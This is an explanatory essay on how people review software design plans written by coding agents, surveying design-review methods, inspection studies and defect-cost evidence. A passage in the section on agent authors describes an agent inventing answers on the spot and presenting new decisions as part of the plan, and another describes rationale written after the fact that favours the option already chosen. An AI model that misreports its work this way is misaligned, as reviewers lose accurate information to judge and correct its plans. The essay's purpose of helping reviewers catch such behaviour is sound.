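A reviewer could use the same method on a design. The library's reviewer might start a new session, change the number of records from two million to 20,000 and leave everything else the same. If the agent still proposes a separate search engine, speed was probably not the reason. Agents vary from run to run, so a single run could mislead, but doing several would take little effort.

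### Whether giving reasons improves the design

Even an unfaithful rationale might be worth asking for if writing it leads to a better design. Parnas and Clements expected a similar benefit for people, because designers who look for the facts a document requires will find some of them before coding starts. Tang, Tran and colleagues (2008) based the conclusion in their title, *Design Reasoning Improves Software Design Quality*, on an experiment with designers who reasoned explicitly. *Does Design Rationale Enhance Creativity?* (2010) found that better rationale correlated with more creative designs, particularly when designers compared trade-offs thoroughly, but good designers may simply be better at both.

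A later paper, *Improving software design reasoning* (2018), points out that people can add a rationale to a decision they made by instinct, so a document full of reasons does not prove that anyone reasoned. Its experiment therefore gave some teams cards reminding them to reason while they designed. For *In Two Minds*, Razavian, Tang and colleagues also intervened during the work, prompting some of 12 student groups to reflect on their own judgments. They studied the quality of the groups' discussions, which they considered a prerequisite for good design. So the evidence from human designers is modest, and it mainly supports reasoning before the decision.

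The timing of a comparison probably matters for agents as well. Hao and colleagues showed that text in a trace can change what a model does next, so a comparison written before the agent chooses can influence the choice, while one written afterwards can do so only if the agent reconsiders. A team could therefore ask for two or three options with their drawbacks, and only then for a recommendation. The model may already favour one option when it starts to write, but a person at least has the chance to choose before seeing the recommendation.

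### How model-written reasons compare with experts' reasons

In *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) compared models' reasons with those of experienced developers. They collected 100 architecture problems from two websites where programmers discuss their work, along with the decision people reached on each problem and the arguments they gave. Five language models then wrote their own arguments.

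The models' arguments covered 63% to 72% of the experts' points, depending on how the researchers prompted them, but only about 27% of the models' arguments matched an expert's. The researchers considered 64% to 69% of the arguments that no expert had mentioned helpful, and only 2% to 3% potentially misleading. Asking the models to reason step by step, or having five agents work together, made little difference to the overall match.

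The models in this study, including GPT-3.5 and an early GPT-4, are several generations old, and current ones would probably do better. The low share of misleading arguments is encouraging for anyone who uses model-written rationale to justify a decision. But the models were giving reasons for decisions that people had made, so those reasons could be relevant and correct without explaining how the people had decided. The same is presumably true of the reasons an agent gives for its own decisions.

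The study also suggests that when a model lists most of the experts' points among many others, it can be hard for a reviewer to tell which reason the decision depends on. The library's agent might list speed, flexibility, popularity and ease of use as advantages of a separate search engine. If the database turns out to be fast enough, the agent can still defend its choice with the other three. A reviewer can prevent this by asking which single fact, if false, would change the recommendation.

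### Whether explanations make people accept wrong advice

A plausible reason can do harm if it persuades a reviewer to approve a bad decision. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge the tone of product reviews and answer law-school admission questions, with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their accuracy. Adding explanations did not improve it further, but made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

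The system in that experiment was much weaker than current models, and many of its explanations just highlighted words in the text. Later work suggests that the outcome depends on how much effort an explanation saves in checking the AI's answer. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI's help. When a maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to verify, people accepted fewer wrong answers. They had little reason to check an explanation when doing so took as much effort as solving the maze.

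Research on software engineers has so far mostly examined their opinions of agents' reasoning. *Useful but Unwieldy* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 36 engineers, who considered the reasoning messages essential for trusting an agent but complained that they were too long, too technical, or read as if the agent were talking to itself. Some engineers read only parts of the messages or stopped reading them. The study shows that explanations affect trust, but not whether the engineers trusted the right decisions. If the maze results carry over, a short reason with a quick way to test it should protect a reviewer better than a long and thoughtful one.

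### What to demand from an agent

A reviewer can avoid relying on an agent's honesty by asking for things that someone else can check. The most basic is evidence that the reviewer can inspect. "Testing showed that the database was too slow" is only another assertion, so the agent should also supply the test, its data and the command that runs it. The reviewer can then repeat the measurement. A saved log is weaker evidence, because the agent could have run the test on the wrong data or misreported the result.

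The agent should also describe at least one rejected alternative in enough detail for someone to estimate what it would take to build and run. For the library, that means stating what the database's own search would need, perhaps an index and a day's work, and what the separate engine would need, perhaps another server and a program to copy every catalogue change to it. The reviewer can give the description to a colleague, or to a different agent that has not seen the recommendation, and ask for an independent estimate. If that estimate differs widely from the agent's, the original comparison may have been unfair. This check works whether or not the agent seriously considered the alternative.

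Finally, the agent should make a prediction that could prove false. "With two million records, a typical search will take more than two seconds" is easier to test than "the database will not scale." If the search takes a fifth of a second, the justification fails, even if the agent was sincere. Some predictions can't be tested until the system is running, and the team can turn those into acceptance criteria.

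Doing this for every reason would take too long. *Abductive Vibe Coding (Extended Abstract)* (Murphy et al., 2026) proposes software that turns an agent's rationale into a checklist of the claims it depends on. Each item comes from the rationale, so a user who doubts one can trace which later conclusions depend on it. For example, the library's staff might know that half of the two million records are duplicates due for deletion. They could then see that they need to reconsider the case for a separate search engine but not the choice of login system.

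The checklist can include only claims that appear in the rationale, and a hurried reviewer may still tick items without testing them. A sound rationale also does not rule out a deliberately concealed flaw.

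## How a design review is carried out

Most procedures for design review date from before coding agents. Parnas and Weiss (1985) wrote *Active Design Reviews* in response to reviews that had become a formality. Reviewers received a large set of documents three or four weeks ahead and often read very little of it. They then attended a presentation by the designers, asked questions to help them follow it, and produced a list of suggestions. Many were administrators with no training in software, and anyone who felt lost could keep quiet to avoid embarrassment. A developer who skims an agent's long plan and approves it is reviewing in much the same way.

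### Questions that make reviewers use the document

Parnas and Weiss worked out their alternative, the active design review, at the US Naval Research Laboratory while redeveloping the flight software of the Navy's A-7E aircraft. In such a review, the designers ask the reviewers questions. Each reviewer gets a questionnaire about one aspect of one part of the design and can answer it only by studying the document.

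The designers must first write down the design's assumptions. For the part of the software that kept track of the aircraft's modes of operation, they stated that the system is always in at least one mode and that changes of mode are instantaneous. A careful programmer could have deduced both assumptions from the available functions, but a reviewer might easily have missed them. The list deliberately repeats information so that reviewers can compare it with the rest of the document and look for contradictions. People who don't program can also use it to check whether the assumptions are true.

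The designers then divide the work into narrow reviews and describe the kind of person each one needs. For the software that controlled the aircraft's devices, hardware experts checked whether each assumption would hold for any likely replacement device. People who had programmed such devices checked whether the assumptions covered everything a program would need. Programmers with general aviation experience compared the assumptions with the functions. Parnas and Weiss thought it might help if these programmers did not know the particular devices, presumably because they could not then fill gaps from memory. A few people also reviewed the design as a whole, in case the questionnaires missed something.

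The review starts with a short overview, and then the reviewers work through their questionnaires separately. The designers read the answers and meet the reviewers one at a time or in small groups. Reviewers may have to defend their answers, and the discussion continues until both sides understand the issue, even if they still disagree. The designers then revise the document and include a discussion of the issues raised.

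The wording of a question affects how much thought a reviewer gives it. One questionnaire includes the question, "Which assumptions tell you that this function can be implemented as described?" If the question were only whether such an assumption existed, a reviewer could say yes without thinking. *Active Reviews for Intermediate Designs* (Clements, 2000) gives more examples, such as telling reviewers to write down the errors each program can raise instead of asking them whether the document defines those errors.

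In the clinic's booking system, for example, the weak record of decision D1 covered only the application's check that a slot is free before saving.

| Question that invites a "yes" | Active version | What the reviewer finds in the weak record |
|---|---|---|
| Does the design prevent double bookings? | Which component rejects the second booking? | The application, but not which copy of it if several are running |
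| Is the check reliable? | Which assumption tells you that the check works when two requests arrive together? | No assumptions |
| Does the design handle errors? | Write down what Ben sees if Ana has just taken his slot. | No answer |

A reviewer who tries to answer the second question may well realise that D1 depends on the number of servers. With the good record, the reviewer would find assumption A1, that only one server runs, and could check it.

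Parnas and Weiss reported finding many more errors than a conventional review would have, but they gave no figures and were judging their own method. Clements tried a variant on a design not yet fully documented. Twelve reviewers spent a day and a half together, mostly writing short programs that used the design to solve problems they expected to face. They raised about two dozen issues. Only a few were discrepancies in the design, and most of the others concerned the organisation's process for using it.

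### Testing an architecture with scenarios

The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM) is a way to evaluate a whole architecture against the qualities an organisation needs from it. Kazman, Klein and Clements (2000) describe nine steps, several of which are presentations. An evaluation team explains the method, the project manager presents the business goals, and the architect presents the architecture and identifies its main design approaches.

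The participants then build a "utility tree". Its root is the overall value of the system, and its main branches are qualities such as performance, security and availability. These divide into narrower concerns and end in scenarios specific enough to test. In one example, if one site loses power, the system must redirect traffic to a second site in under three seconds. "The architecture shall be robust" would not qualify, because nobody could show it to be false. The participants rate each scenario high, medium or low for its importance and for the risk of failing to achieve it. Because time is limited, the evaluators focus on the highest-priority scenarios.

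For each scenario, the architect traces what would happen through the components while the evaluators ask questions. The evaluators record a decision as a risk if it may cause trouble, or if it is important and nobody has made it yet. They record a sound decision as a "non-risk", together with the assumptions that make it sound, and have to justify it again if those assumptions change. A property that strongly affects some quality is a sensitivity point, and if it affects more than one quality, it is also a trade-off point. For instance, stronger encryption makes a system more secure but takes more processing time.

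Later, a larger group that includes users, testers and maintainers suggests its own scenarios, some of them extreme, such as half the servers failing. Each person gets votes equal to 30% of the number of scenarios. If the scenarios with the most votes differ a lot from the architect's priorities, the architect may have overlooked something that other people need. The evaluators analyse these scenarios in the same way and present the risks, sensitivity points and trade-off points to everyone.

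Suppose someone at the clinic remembers how busy the website gets on Mondays and suggests the scenario "two servers receive the same booking at once". The evaluators could record it roughly as follows, under the headings of the ATAM template.

| Part of the analysis | Entry for the booking system |
|---|---|
| Quality | Reliability: no two patients may hold the same slot (R1) |
| Environment | Monday morning, with two servers running |
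| Stimulus | Ana's request reaches one server and Ben's reaches the other at the same moment |
| Required response | One patient gets the slot and the other sees the next free time |
| Decision involved | D1: the application uses a lock while it checks the slot and saves the booking |
| Reasoning | Each server uses its own lock, finds the slot free and saves a booking |
| Result | Both patients get the slot, so D1 is a risk |

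The scenario breaks A1 and overturns D1, and reviewers could think of it without access to the hosting company's control panel. The number of servers is also a trade-off point, since a second server keeps the website fast on Mondays but makes the lock useless. A database constraint would still work with a second server.

A full evaluation takes about three days of meetings, with a break of several weeks in the middle. At the telephone company AT&T, which had reviewed about 300 large projects with its own procedure, the average review took 70 staff days (Abowd, Bass and colleagues, 1997, *Recommended Best Industrial Practice for Software Architecture Evaluation*). Project managers there thought the reviews cut project costs by 10%, so a review would break even on a project of 700 staff days. The 10% figure is based on the managers' impressions and comes from a time when writing the code took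 most of a project's staff days. An agent might build the clinic's whole system in less time than the meetings would take.

### Examining one decision at a time

Decision-centric review takes less effort and suits records like D1 particularly well. Van Heesch (2012) describes the method in *Architecture Decisions*, and *Decision-Centric Architecture Reviews* (van Heesch, Eloranta and colleagues, 2014) later presented it to a wider readership. The reviewers examine each decision against its "forces", which are anything that pushes the architect towards or away from an option, including requirements, costs, the team's experience and other decisions. For example, keeping a database in memory makes a system respond faster, and the team may already know the technology. But the data is less safe if the power fails, and a backup power supply costs money.

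The architect and someone who represents management and customers each prepare a short presentation. Two to four reviewers study the slides beforehand and list the decisions and forces they find. At the session, everyone corrects the list, and a reviewer draws a diagram showing which decisions caused or depend on others. Each participant distributes 100 points among the decisions, and the review continues with the seven to ten that have the highest totals.

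Members of the project team write up these decisions, with the alternatives and the forces on each side. The group discusses each decision for 15 to 20 minutes and looks for further forces against it. Everyone then votes green for good, yellow for acceptable or red for reconsider, and gives a reason. The reviewers write a report and check it with the architect.

Van Heesch reports on three such reviews at Metso Automation in Finland, of systems that averaged 600,000 lines of code. In sessions of at most five hours, the participants identified 21 decisions per system on average and evaluated seven. Those interviewed afterwards estimated that the list covered roughly the most important 75% of the significant decisions. Including preparation and reporting, the average review took 73 person-hours, or about nine working days, although van Heesch's summary gives the figure as under five days. Van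 Heesch did not count the faults the reviews found or missed, so the evidence for the method's value is the participants' opinion of it.

Participants found the forces hardest to write down, especially if they had never documented a decision before. An agent could easily draft this part, but it might choose forces that favour the option it has already picked. For D1, it could list the risk of changing the live bookings table and leave out the busy Mondays. People would then do better to spend the session looking for missing forces than checking those listed.

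### A review that takes a few hours

*Pattern-Based Architecture Reviews* (Harrison and Avgeriou, 2012) presents an even lighter method, designed for small teams with tight deadlines and little documentation. The method relies on architecture patterns, which are standard ways of arranging a system's parts. In the "layers" pattern, for instance, each part uses the services of the part below. Layers can make it easier to undo an operation that fails halfway, but they can also slow the system down because each request has to pass through several of them.

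A reviewer from outside the project meets the developers, who don't have to prepare anything. They agree on the system's most important qualities, draw the architecture on a whiteboard and identify its patterns. The reviewer then compares the known strengths and weaknesses of each pattern with those qualities, and afterwards sends the team a short summary.

Harrison and Avgeriou tried the method on nine projects, about half of them by students. The reviews found an average of nearly four issues per project, including one major issue, and each took 4 to 11 staff hours in total. One project had a layered architecture with a path that bypassed the layers to gain speed. Harrison and Avgeriou counted six reviews as successes because the team found them useful and acted on the results. The others may have fallen short for reasons such as an inexperienced reviewer and requirements that nobody had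 settled with the user.

A reviewer can realistically spend a few hours on a system that an agent can build in a day. An experienced reviewer would probably catch D1 this way, because locks held in one server's memory are well known to cause trouble when a system grows. But the method depends heavily on the reviewer's knowledge, and Harrison and Avgeriou accept that it won't find obscure problems, such as slow responses caused by complex interactions between components.

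### Looking for ways to attack the system

Threat modelling is a security design review in which the team asks how someone could misuse the system. It starts with a diagram of where data comes from, where it goes and where the system stores it. The team marks the "trust boundaries", where data passes between parts that the team trusts to different degrees. At the clinic, one boundary lies between patients' browsers and the website, and another between the website and the company that sends text messages.

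The team then considers what could go wrong at each boundary. Many teams use STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft. Its letters stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one shouldn't have). For each threat, the team changes the design, adds a safeguard or accepts the risk, and records the choice so someone can test it later.

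Even if the clinic replaces D1 with a database constraint, one person could reserve every slot under invented names. A patient might also see a stranger's details by changing the appointment number in a web address, unless the server checks who owns each appointment. Neither problem violates R1, so a review focused on double bookings could easily miss both.

Threat modelling covers only the data flows in the diagram. If the agent adds an outside error-reporting service while coding, patients' names could leave the clinic through a connection that nobody reviewed.

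### When the author is an agent

An agent can answer a questionnaire's follow-up questions immediately and redraft the plan in minutes, so a team doesn't need to save its questions for one large meeting. The team can review the bookings table in the morning and the text messages in the afternoon, before the agent builds anything that depends on either.

The agent may invent its answers. Kazman and colleagues mention that human architects often reply that they haven't made a decision yet, and the evaluators then flag the gap. An agent may instead make the decision on the spot and describe it as if it had always been part of the design. If a reviewer asks which component rejects the second booking, the agent might reply that the database does, although the plan contains no such constraint. A design with that constraint would be better than D1, but a reviewer who accepted the answer without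 checking would approve a plan that still had the fault.

In Clements' reviews, the designer may not help or give hints while the reviewers try to use the design. If they get stuck, the designer can get them moving again, but someone records where and why they got stuck, because the document was inadequate at that point. Reviewers of an agent's plan could likewise try to answer their questions from the plan alone before asking the agent. The agent would then have to quote the passage that answers the question or label its reply as a new decision. New decisions would go into the plan with their assumptions and evidence, and the reviewers would examine them like any others.

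An agent told to fix one section may also rewrite others, so the team should compare the old and new drafts and ask the relevant questions again wherever the text has changed. A dependency diagram, like the one in decision-centric review, helps them find unchanged decisions that no longer make sense. For example, if the agent replaces the lock with a database constraint, the team should review the plan for updating the live table again, even if its wording is the same.

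It may also be harder to find reviewers who care about the result. Clements chose programmers who would have to use the design in their own work, and the designer wanted the review to train them and win their support. If an agent writes every component, no programmer has to work with an awkward connection between two of them. But the design still affects other people, so the clinic could invite a receptionist, the IT manager and whoever handles failures at night, and ask each for scenarios from their own work.

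Abowd and colleagues recommend that evaluators come from outside the project. Someone who has spent a day directing the agent has helped write the plan and probably shares some of its assumptions, so they should not be its only reviewer.

### Models as reviewers

A team without enough people to review the plan can ask another model to do it. This helps only to the extent that the reviewer makes different mistakes from the author. Using a new session helps because the reviewer has not seen the conversation that led the author to its decision. A model from another company may help further, although companies train their models on much of the same public text.

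The reviewer may also need different information. Five models that read the same configuration file could all conclude that the clinic has one server. To discover that A1 is false, one of them would need access to the hosting company's control panel. Without it, a model could at best notice that the evidence for A1 is weak and ask a person to check.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes how the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of its employees. The tasks were not design reviews, so the result does not show how well a model would judge a plan, but it is a reason not to let a model's approval replace a person's. A model might also favour the kind of plan it tends to write, and starting a new session would not fix that. If a model is asked to choose between its own plan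 and a colleague's, the team should therefore give its answer little weight.

Adding more models may not help much, since five agents together did about as well as one in Zhou and colleagues' study of architecture decisions. A long list of comments can also make an important objection easy to miss.

Asking a model active questions is therefore probably more useful than asking it for general comments. If the model has to quote the passage that answers each question, a person can check the answer in seconds. If it can't find a passage, the plan may have a gap.

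A team can also measure how well its model reviewer works by giving it plans with known faults. The clinic could submit the plan ten times with D1 and ten times with the database constraint instead. If the model warns of double bookings in nine of the first ten reviews but also in eight of the second ten, the clinic learns almost nothing from the warning.

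## How many defects design reviews catch

Most published results on design reviews don't measure the share of defects that reviewers catch, because nobody knows how many defects a real plan contains. If the clinic plants the same fault in ten plans, though, it knows how many warnings to expect.

A design review can be measured by the share of defects it finds, the number of issues it raises, or the money it saves. These measures are easy to confuse, and a good result on one does not imply a good result on the others. Suppose a plan contains ten defects and its reviewers write 30 comments, six of which each identify a different defect. The reviewers have found 60% of the defects and raised 30 issues, but they could have raised 50 issues by complaining about the wording. The review may also have saved money, but a study can estimate how much only by comparing the project with similar work that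 had no review or a different kind of review.

### Inspections at IBM and Aetna

The best-known detection rates come from formal inspections at IBM, described in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976). Teams inspected each part of a program twice, once when the design was complete and once when the code first compiled cleanly. A team had about four members: a trained moderator, the designer, the programmer and a tester. They studied the design separately and then met for up to two hours. The programmer explained how they would implement every branch of the design's logic, and the others pointed out errors as they noticed them. The moderator wrote each one down and the team moved on, because the meeting was for finding errors, not discussing solutions.

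At the insurance company Aetna, two programmers used the method on a business program of 4,439 statements. The design and code inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements. Testing found another 8 per thousand, and six months of use turned up no more, so the inspections had found 82% of the known errors. The true rate would be lower if the program still contained undiscovered errors. In a second case, from systems programming, the two inspections found about two thirds of the errors reported during development.

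Both rates combine the design inspection with the code inspection. Fagan pointed out that in the second case each inspection must have found less than two thirds on its own, but he gave no separate figures, so even the most favourable of these early results does not include a detection rate for design review alone.

Fagan calculated the time saved by design and code inspections separately, for part of a large operating system that three programmers designed and 13 others coded. The design inspection saved a net 94 hours of programmers' time per thousand lines of code and the code inspection saved 51, but a third inspection, after the first tests, took 20 more than it saved. In later testing, the inspected code had 38% fewer errors than code checked in walk-throughs, which are looser meetings led by the code's author. The paper does not mention assigning work to the two methods at random,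 so the code or the people may also have differed. At Aetna, the only comparison was with a software forecast that the program would take 62 programmer days. It took 46.5.

None of these figures apply to a typical agent's plan, because the designs at IBM were much more detailed. Each design statement corresponded to between three and ten instructions in the finished code, so a program of 1,000 instructions had a design of roughly 100 to 330 statements. Inspectors checked the design for defects such as undefined constants and missing default values. A ten-line plan like the one in Anthropic's lesson leaves out these details, so the errors would first appear in the code. The inspections were also slow. Teams covered the design for about 130 lines of code per hour, so a 10,000-line system would need about 77 hours of meetings, plus preparation time.

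### Experiments with reviewers

*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) reports a randomised experiment during a real project at Lucent Technologies, a telephone equipment maker. The experiment covered code rather than designs, but it shows how hard it is to measure a detection rate even under good conditions. Over 18 months, the researchers randomly varied how 88 pieces of code were inspected. Each piece had one, two or four reviewers, drawn at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers. Some pieces had a second inspection by another team, and for some of those the author had to fix the defects the first team had found before the second team started.

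Teams of two reviewers found as many defects as teams of four, and both found more than a single reviewer. Splitting four reviewers into two teams didn't change the number found. When two teams of two inspected the code in turn, with repairs in between, the median wait rose from about 10 working days to 20. The researchers stopped this arrangement after only four inspections because it was delaying the project. All the code was inspected, so the experiment compares kinds of inspection but doesn't measure the benefit of inspection itself.

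The researchers also tried to estimate how many defects the reviewers had missed, using a method biologists use to count fish, which relies on how often two samples contain the same individuals. If one reviewer finds 6 defects, another finds 5, and 3 are on both lists, the estimated total is 6 × 5 ÷ 3 = 10, of which the reviewers have found 8. But at Lucent the lists often had nothing in common, which would have meant dividing by zero, so the researchers abandoned the method. The lack of overlap is a bad sign, because if two experienced people find entirely different defects in the same code, each is probably missing a lot.

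Counting the issues that reviewers recorded at their meetings would have overstated the number of defects found more than fivefold. Only 18% of the issues were defects in how the program worked, while 60% concerned readability or coding style and 22% led to no change.

The experiments closest to design review used requirements documents. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, had graduate students search specifications for faults. Some used their own judgment, some used a checklist, and others followed a systematic procedure for finding one class of fault. Those who followed the procedure found more faults, while the checklist was no better than unaided judgment. Porter and Votta got the same ranking when they repeated the experiment with professional developers. These results are probably the best experimental support for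 the narrow tasks that Parnas and Weiss recommended.

Meetings added little to the students' results, because the new faults found there were offset by faults that someone had found alone but the group never recorded. Porter and colleagues also cite a study of 50 design inspections in which only about 5% of defects were first found at the meeting, compared with 30% in their own code inspections. A team with four hours to review an agent's plan would therefore probably find more defects by having two people read it separately, each looking for different things, than by spending most of the time in a meeting.

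### Risks found in architectures

Bass, Nord and colleagues (2006), in *Risk Themes Discovered Through Architecture Evaluations*, analysed the reports on 18 systems evaluated by the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which developed ATAM. Twelve of the systems were for the US Department of Defense. In each report, the evaluators had grouped the individual risks into a few broader themes, for a total of 99 themes, or five to six per system.

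Of these, 57 were risks of omission, where the architects had failed to decide or investigate something. Another 25 were risks of commission, where a decision they had made could cause trouble, and the other 17 were neither. Boeing applied the same rules to 28 themes from its own evaluations and counted 16 omissions and 11 commissions. At Aetna, about half the errors that inspectors found were logic errors, and most of those were things missing from the program. Omissions, like the missing assumption in the clinic's weak record of D1, are hard to find by reading a document from start to finish.

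The counts partly reflect the evaluators' expertise. Evaluation teams often included experts in performance, which was one of the most common themes. It came up in 8 of the 10 systems whose owners had named performance as a goal, and in 5 of the 8 whose owners had not. Bass and colleagues concluded that the goal did not predict the theme, though with only 18 systems they could easily have missed a moderate link. The projects may also have been unusually risky, because someone had to ask the institute for an evaluation and the system had to be large or complex enough to justify the cost.

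The analysis had no comparison group and did not establish which risks later caused trouble or which problems the evaluators had missed. The five or six themes per system could therefore cover nearly all of each system's problems or only a small part of them.

A low count is just as hard to interpret. *Architecture and Production Readiness Reviews in Practice* (Cusick, 2013) describes reviews at the legal services division of the publisher Wolters Kluwer, where six architecture reviews in the first half of 2012 raised few technical issues. The designs may have been good, or the reviewers may have missed problems. Project teams had usually worked on the designs for weeks or months, and Cusick considered it nearly impossible for reviewers to catch up properly in a one-hour meeting.

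In the same six months, the division made 55 checks on software about to go into use, and 10 of them needed a meeting. Those meetings found specific gaps, such as database queries that nobody had reviewed and missing scripts for undoing a failed release. These checks were probably easier than the design reviews, since the software already existed and the reviewers had a checklist that the company extended after each problem in production. Neither kind of review had a comparison group.

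Some of the value of an architecture review would not appear in a count of defects. One of the company's architects planned to build a feature for moving data between systems. The plan might have worked well, but a reviewer pointed out that the company already owned a tool that could do it.

### Savings and everyday practice

The claims about saving money have the least evidence. In *Architecture reviews*, Maranzano, Rozsypal and colleagues (2005) looked back on the review programme that began at AT&T and wrote that it aimed to find problems before they became costly to fix and to keep senior managers informed. The 10% saving that Abowd and colleagues reported was an estimate by AT&T's project managers, who had to imagine how each reviewed project would have gone without a review.

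Most companies also review architecture less thoroughly than AT&T or the Software Engineering Institute did. *Software Architecture Review* (Babar and Gorton, 2009) surveyed practitioners and found that most relied on informal methods and their own experience, and rarely brought in reviewers from outside the project. According to Cusick, 56% of respondents described their practices as informal and only 5% used models of the system. The published results come mainly from organisations with trained reviewers and a fixed procedure, so an ordinary design review probably catches fewer defects.

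### Whether late fixes cost more

A review that catches few defects can still be worthwhile if those defects would have been very expensive to fix later. Fagan put the cost of fixing a defect late at 10 to 100 times the cost of fixing it early. The teaching page *Improving Quality Through Software Inspections* mentions a German company where a defect found in testing cost 14.5 times as much to correct as one found by inspection, and a defect found by a customer cost 68 times as much.

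*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced the origins of the claim that defects become more expensive to fix the later they are found. Nearly every citation led back to Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) or related work. Boehm's cost curve drew on large systems from the 1970s and rose about a hundredfold before the software was delivered. The data behind it are no longer available. A later report listed nine sources for the effect. Only Boehm's book was based on real projects, and several of the others were invented examples.

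Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had recorded their work to the minute. For each stage of checking, the researchers divided the time spent by the number of defects removed. These are the median times for defects that entered during design:

| When developers removed the design defect | Median minutes per defect |
|---|---|
| The designer's own review | 11 |
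| Group inspection of the design | 8 |
| The programmer's own review of the code | 10 |
| Group inspection of the code | 9 |
| Tests of single components | 11 |
| Tests of components working together | 17 |
| Tests of the whole system | 13 |
| Acceptance tests with users | 14 |

The differences in the table were not statistically significant. The time to remove requirements defects rose from 13 minutes to 33 at the worst stage, which was not significant either. The only significant increase was for mistakes made in planning, which took 8 minutes to remove at the first review and 24 in component tests, a threefold increase and far less than a hundredfold one.

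This is strong evidence against a universal law, but weaker evidence about decisions like D1. The projects were small, typically lasting two months with six or seven people, and the data stopped at delivery. A "defect" could be a typing error, and about a quarter of the fixes were to documentation. All the teams used the Team Software Process, which makes developers check their work at every stage, and two of the four researchers worked for the institute that created it. The table also compares different defects, since those that reached system testing were the ones that earlier checks had missed.

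Other evidence collected by Menzies and colleagues suggests that the added cost of fixing a defect late depends heavily on the type of defect and the size of the system. At one NASA centre, some non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late. At a workshop, participants from Toshiba and IBM reported that defects in large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much to fix after delivery as early on, although they did not supply the data. On a million-line missile defence system, fixing the design took about twice as much effort as fixing the code, and costs rose only slowly. Boehm attributed this to the team dealing with the risks in the architecture first. If so, costs may sometimes stay flat because of good early review, so flat costs are a weak argument for skipping it.

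Nearly all these figures measure people's time, and agents can now do much of that work. If the clinic finds D1 before launch, an agent might move the check into the database in a few minutes. After launch, the fix might take no longer, but someone would also have to find the double bookings, phone the patients and change a table that reception is using. So the case for catching a design defect early now depends more on how it affects people and data than on how much code it affects.

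### What code review finds

Code reviews, too, mostly find problems other than malfunctions. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) classified 388 defects from nine industry reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. Three quarters were faults in structure, naming or documentation that made the code harder to understand or change but had no effect on what a user would see. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* found the same 75:25 split among more than 1,400 changes made during reviews in two projects. At Lucent, the share of such problems was 77%, excluding false alarms.

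Such faults can still slow later work. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment with two versions of a system that did the same things, one with a worse structure. Adding a feature to the worse one took 28% longer, and fixing errors took 36% longer. An approved plan rarely covers names or duplicated code, so a team that replaces code review with design review misses most of these faults. This matters most for systems that people will keep changing for years.

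The number of comments on a design probably also overstates how many defects the review prevents in the code. Mäntylä and Lassenius mention an industrial study of document inspections in which only 17% of the faults would have carried through into the code. At that rate, 30 comments on a design would prevent about five defects in the code.

### Adding up the checks

Whether design review or code review leaves fewer defects depends on where the defects come from and what the other checks catch. The calculation is simple:

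remaining defects = the sum, over each origin, of: number introduced × (1 − first check's detection rate) × (1 − second check's detection rate) × …

Suppose an agent's system starts with 40 design defects and 60 implementation defects. A design review catches 60% of the design defects and none of the others, which leaves 16 + 60 = 76 defects. Tests then catch half of each kind, leaving 8 + 30 = 38. Suppose a code review would instead catch 60% of the implementation defects and none of the design defects. All these numbers are invented, though 60% happens to match Boehm and Victor Basili's estimate, cited by Mäntylä and Lassenius, of the share of defects that reviews of all kinds catch.

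| Checks | Design defects left | Implementation defects left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Design review only | 16 | 60 | 76 |
| Tests only | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Design review, then tests | 8 | 30 | 38 |
| Code review, then tests | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| Both reviews, then tests | 8 | 12 | 20 |

With these numbers, code review does better than design review because there are more implementation defects to catch. But tests are probably worse at finding design defects than implementation defects, particularly if the agent wrote them from the same misunderstanding as the design. If tests catch only a fifth of the design defects, about 43 defects remain after design review and tests, compared with 44 after code review and tests. And if the agent introduces only 20 implementation defects, design review leaves 18 defects and code review leaves 24, even under the original assumption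 about tests.

The multiplication is exact if each rate covers only the defects that reach that check. Using rates measured separately assumes that a defect missed by one check is no harder for the next to catch, which is often untrue. A reviewer who thinks the clinic has one server will approve D1, and a tester with the same belief will run the test on one server and see it pass. The calculation also gives every defect the same weight, so a double booking counts as much as a misspelled label.

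### Applying the figures to agents

None of these studies examined a design by an agent, so a team can't use them to estimate how many defects such a design will have or what share of them its reviewers will catch. Even the finding about omissions may not apply, because an evaluator might classify an agent's guesses as decisions.

The findings about reviewers are more likely to hold, because the reviewers are still people. Two people who read a plan separately will probably still find different faults, and giving reviewers a specific task should still work better than giving them a general checklist. But people spent a long time writing the documents in those experiments. Reviewers may read less carefully when the agent can produce another version in a minute.

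A team can measure its own detection rate by recording every defect that appears after it approves a plan and noting whether it came from the design or the code. If reviewers caught 12 design defects over three months and 8 more appeared later, the rate so far is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and it will fall if more appear. The team would first have to agree how to classify cases like the clinic's time-zone error, which the plan never mentioned.

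## How people review agents' plans

People who use coding agents at work often skim the plans. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten of these users, nine of them at large software companies, about when they ask for a plan and how they read it. Six said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or accepted them with little scrutiny. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One read at most a page before accepting, and later found that a section they skipped would have saved them 30 minutes during deployment.

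When interviewees accepted a plan quickly, it was often because the change would be easy to undo or because they expected to inspect the result. One spent less than five minutes on a plan and then read the resulting code line by line. That is a sensible way to divide the effort, but it depends on someone reading the code. If a team stops reading code because it now reviews plans, a five-minute plan review may be the only human check. Another interviewee already barely reviewed finished code because they had seen the design in the plan.

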